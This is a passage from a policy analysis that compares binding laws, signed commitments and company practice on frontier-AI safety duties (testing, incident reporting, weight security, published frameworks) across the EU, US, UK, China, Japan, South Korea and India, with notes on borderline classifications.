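The table below combines the autumn texts with the earlier laws and commitments. It counts only duties on frontier developers that concern severe risks, and uses four marks:

- **Binding law** means that a law in force or due to start in January 2027 requires the duty, at least indirectly.
- **Signed commitment** means that the government has adopted or signed a non-binding text containing the duty.
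- **Company practice only** means that developers there do it or have promised to, without such a text from their government.
- **Absent** means none of these.

Membership of the Hiroshima Friends Group does not count, because Friends support only the "spirit" of the process.

| | Published safety framework | Testing before release | Incident reporting | Protection of model weights | Public model reports |
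|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Signed commitment | Binding law | Binding law | Binding law | Signed commitment |
| US federal government | Signed commitment | Signed commitment | Signed commitment | Signed commitment | Signed commitment |
| US states (California, New York, Illinois) | Binding law | Binding law | Binding law | Binding law | Binding law |
| United Kingdom | Signed commitment | Signed commitment | Signed commitment | Signed commitment | Signed commitment |
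| China | Company practice only | Company practice only | Absent | Company practice only | Company practice only |
| Japan | Signed commitment | Signed commitment | Signed commitment | Signed commitment | Signed commitment |
| South Korea | Company practice only | Binding law | Absent | Company practice only | Company practice only |
| India | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Testing is the only duty that is legally binding anywhere outside Europe and the United States. The autumn declarations don't change any of the marks. China, South Korea, India and the American government signed neither. Britain and Japan may have signed in Paris, but they had already accepted more detailed wording in the Hiroshima Code.

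### The closest calls

The EU's rules are the most detailed, but it has two "signed commitment" marks because the safety framework and the model report both come from the voluntary Code of Practice, and the public may see only summaries of them. If the duty were to inform a regulator instead of the public, the EU would have binding law in both columns.

American states require testing and security for model weights only indirectly, by making developers follow the frameworks they wrote themselves. A state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so "signed commitment" would be too weak a label for these requirements.

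The marks for Britain, Japan and the American federal government rest mainly on the Hiroshima Code, which all three adopted as G7 members in 2023. That basis is weakest for the United States, which adopted the Code under a different president. The Trump administration has its own voluntary testing agreements with developers, and the White House accord of September commits six companies to monitoring and outside evaluation. Without the Code, the United States would therefore keep its mark for testing but might lose those for published frameworks and weight protection.

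China is the hardest jurisdiction to classify. Content tests are compulsory there, so a looser table would show "binding law" for testing. For severe risks, there are only 17 companies' promises to do red-teaming and the tests run by Shanghai AI Laboratory. The mark for safety frameworks is generous because it is based only on the laboratory's framework.

The table shows incident reporting as absent in China because neither the country's cybersecurity rules nor its content rules clearly require a developer to report that its own agent has broken into someone else's system.

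South Korea counts as having "binding law" on testing because its risk assessments are compulsory, even though the fines are small and delayed. Its duty to monitor incidents doesn't count as reporting, because a company could submit its results to the ministry without reporting individual incidents when they happen. A ministry rule specifying which incidents companies must report, and by when, would be enough to change that.

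India comes closest on testing. Sarvam AI promised in February to improve evaluations in different languages, but the promise does not cover severe risks or tests before release. The Indian government also supported the Seoul ministers' statement on shared risk thresholds, so it has accepted that some models may need limits, but it has not yet asked developers to do anything about them.
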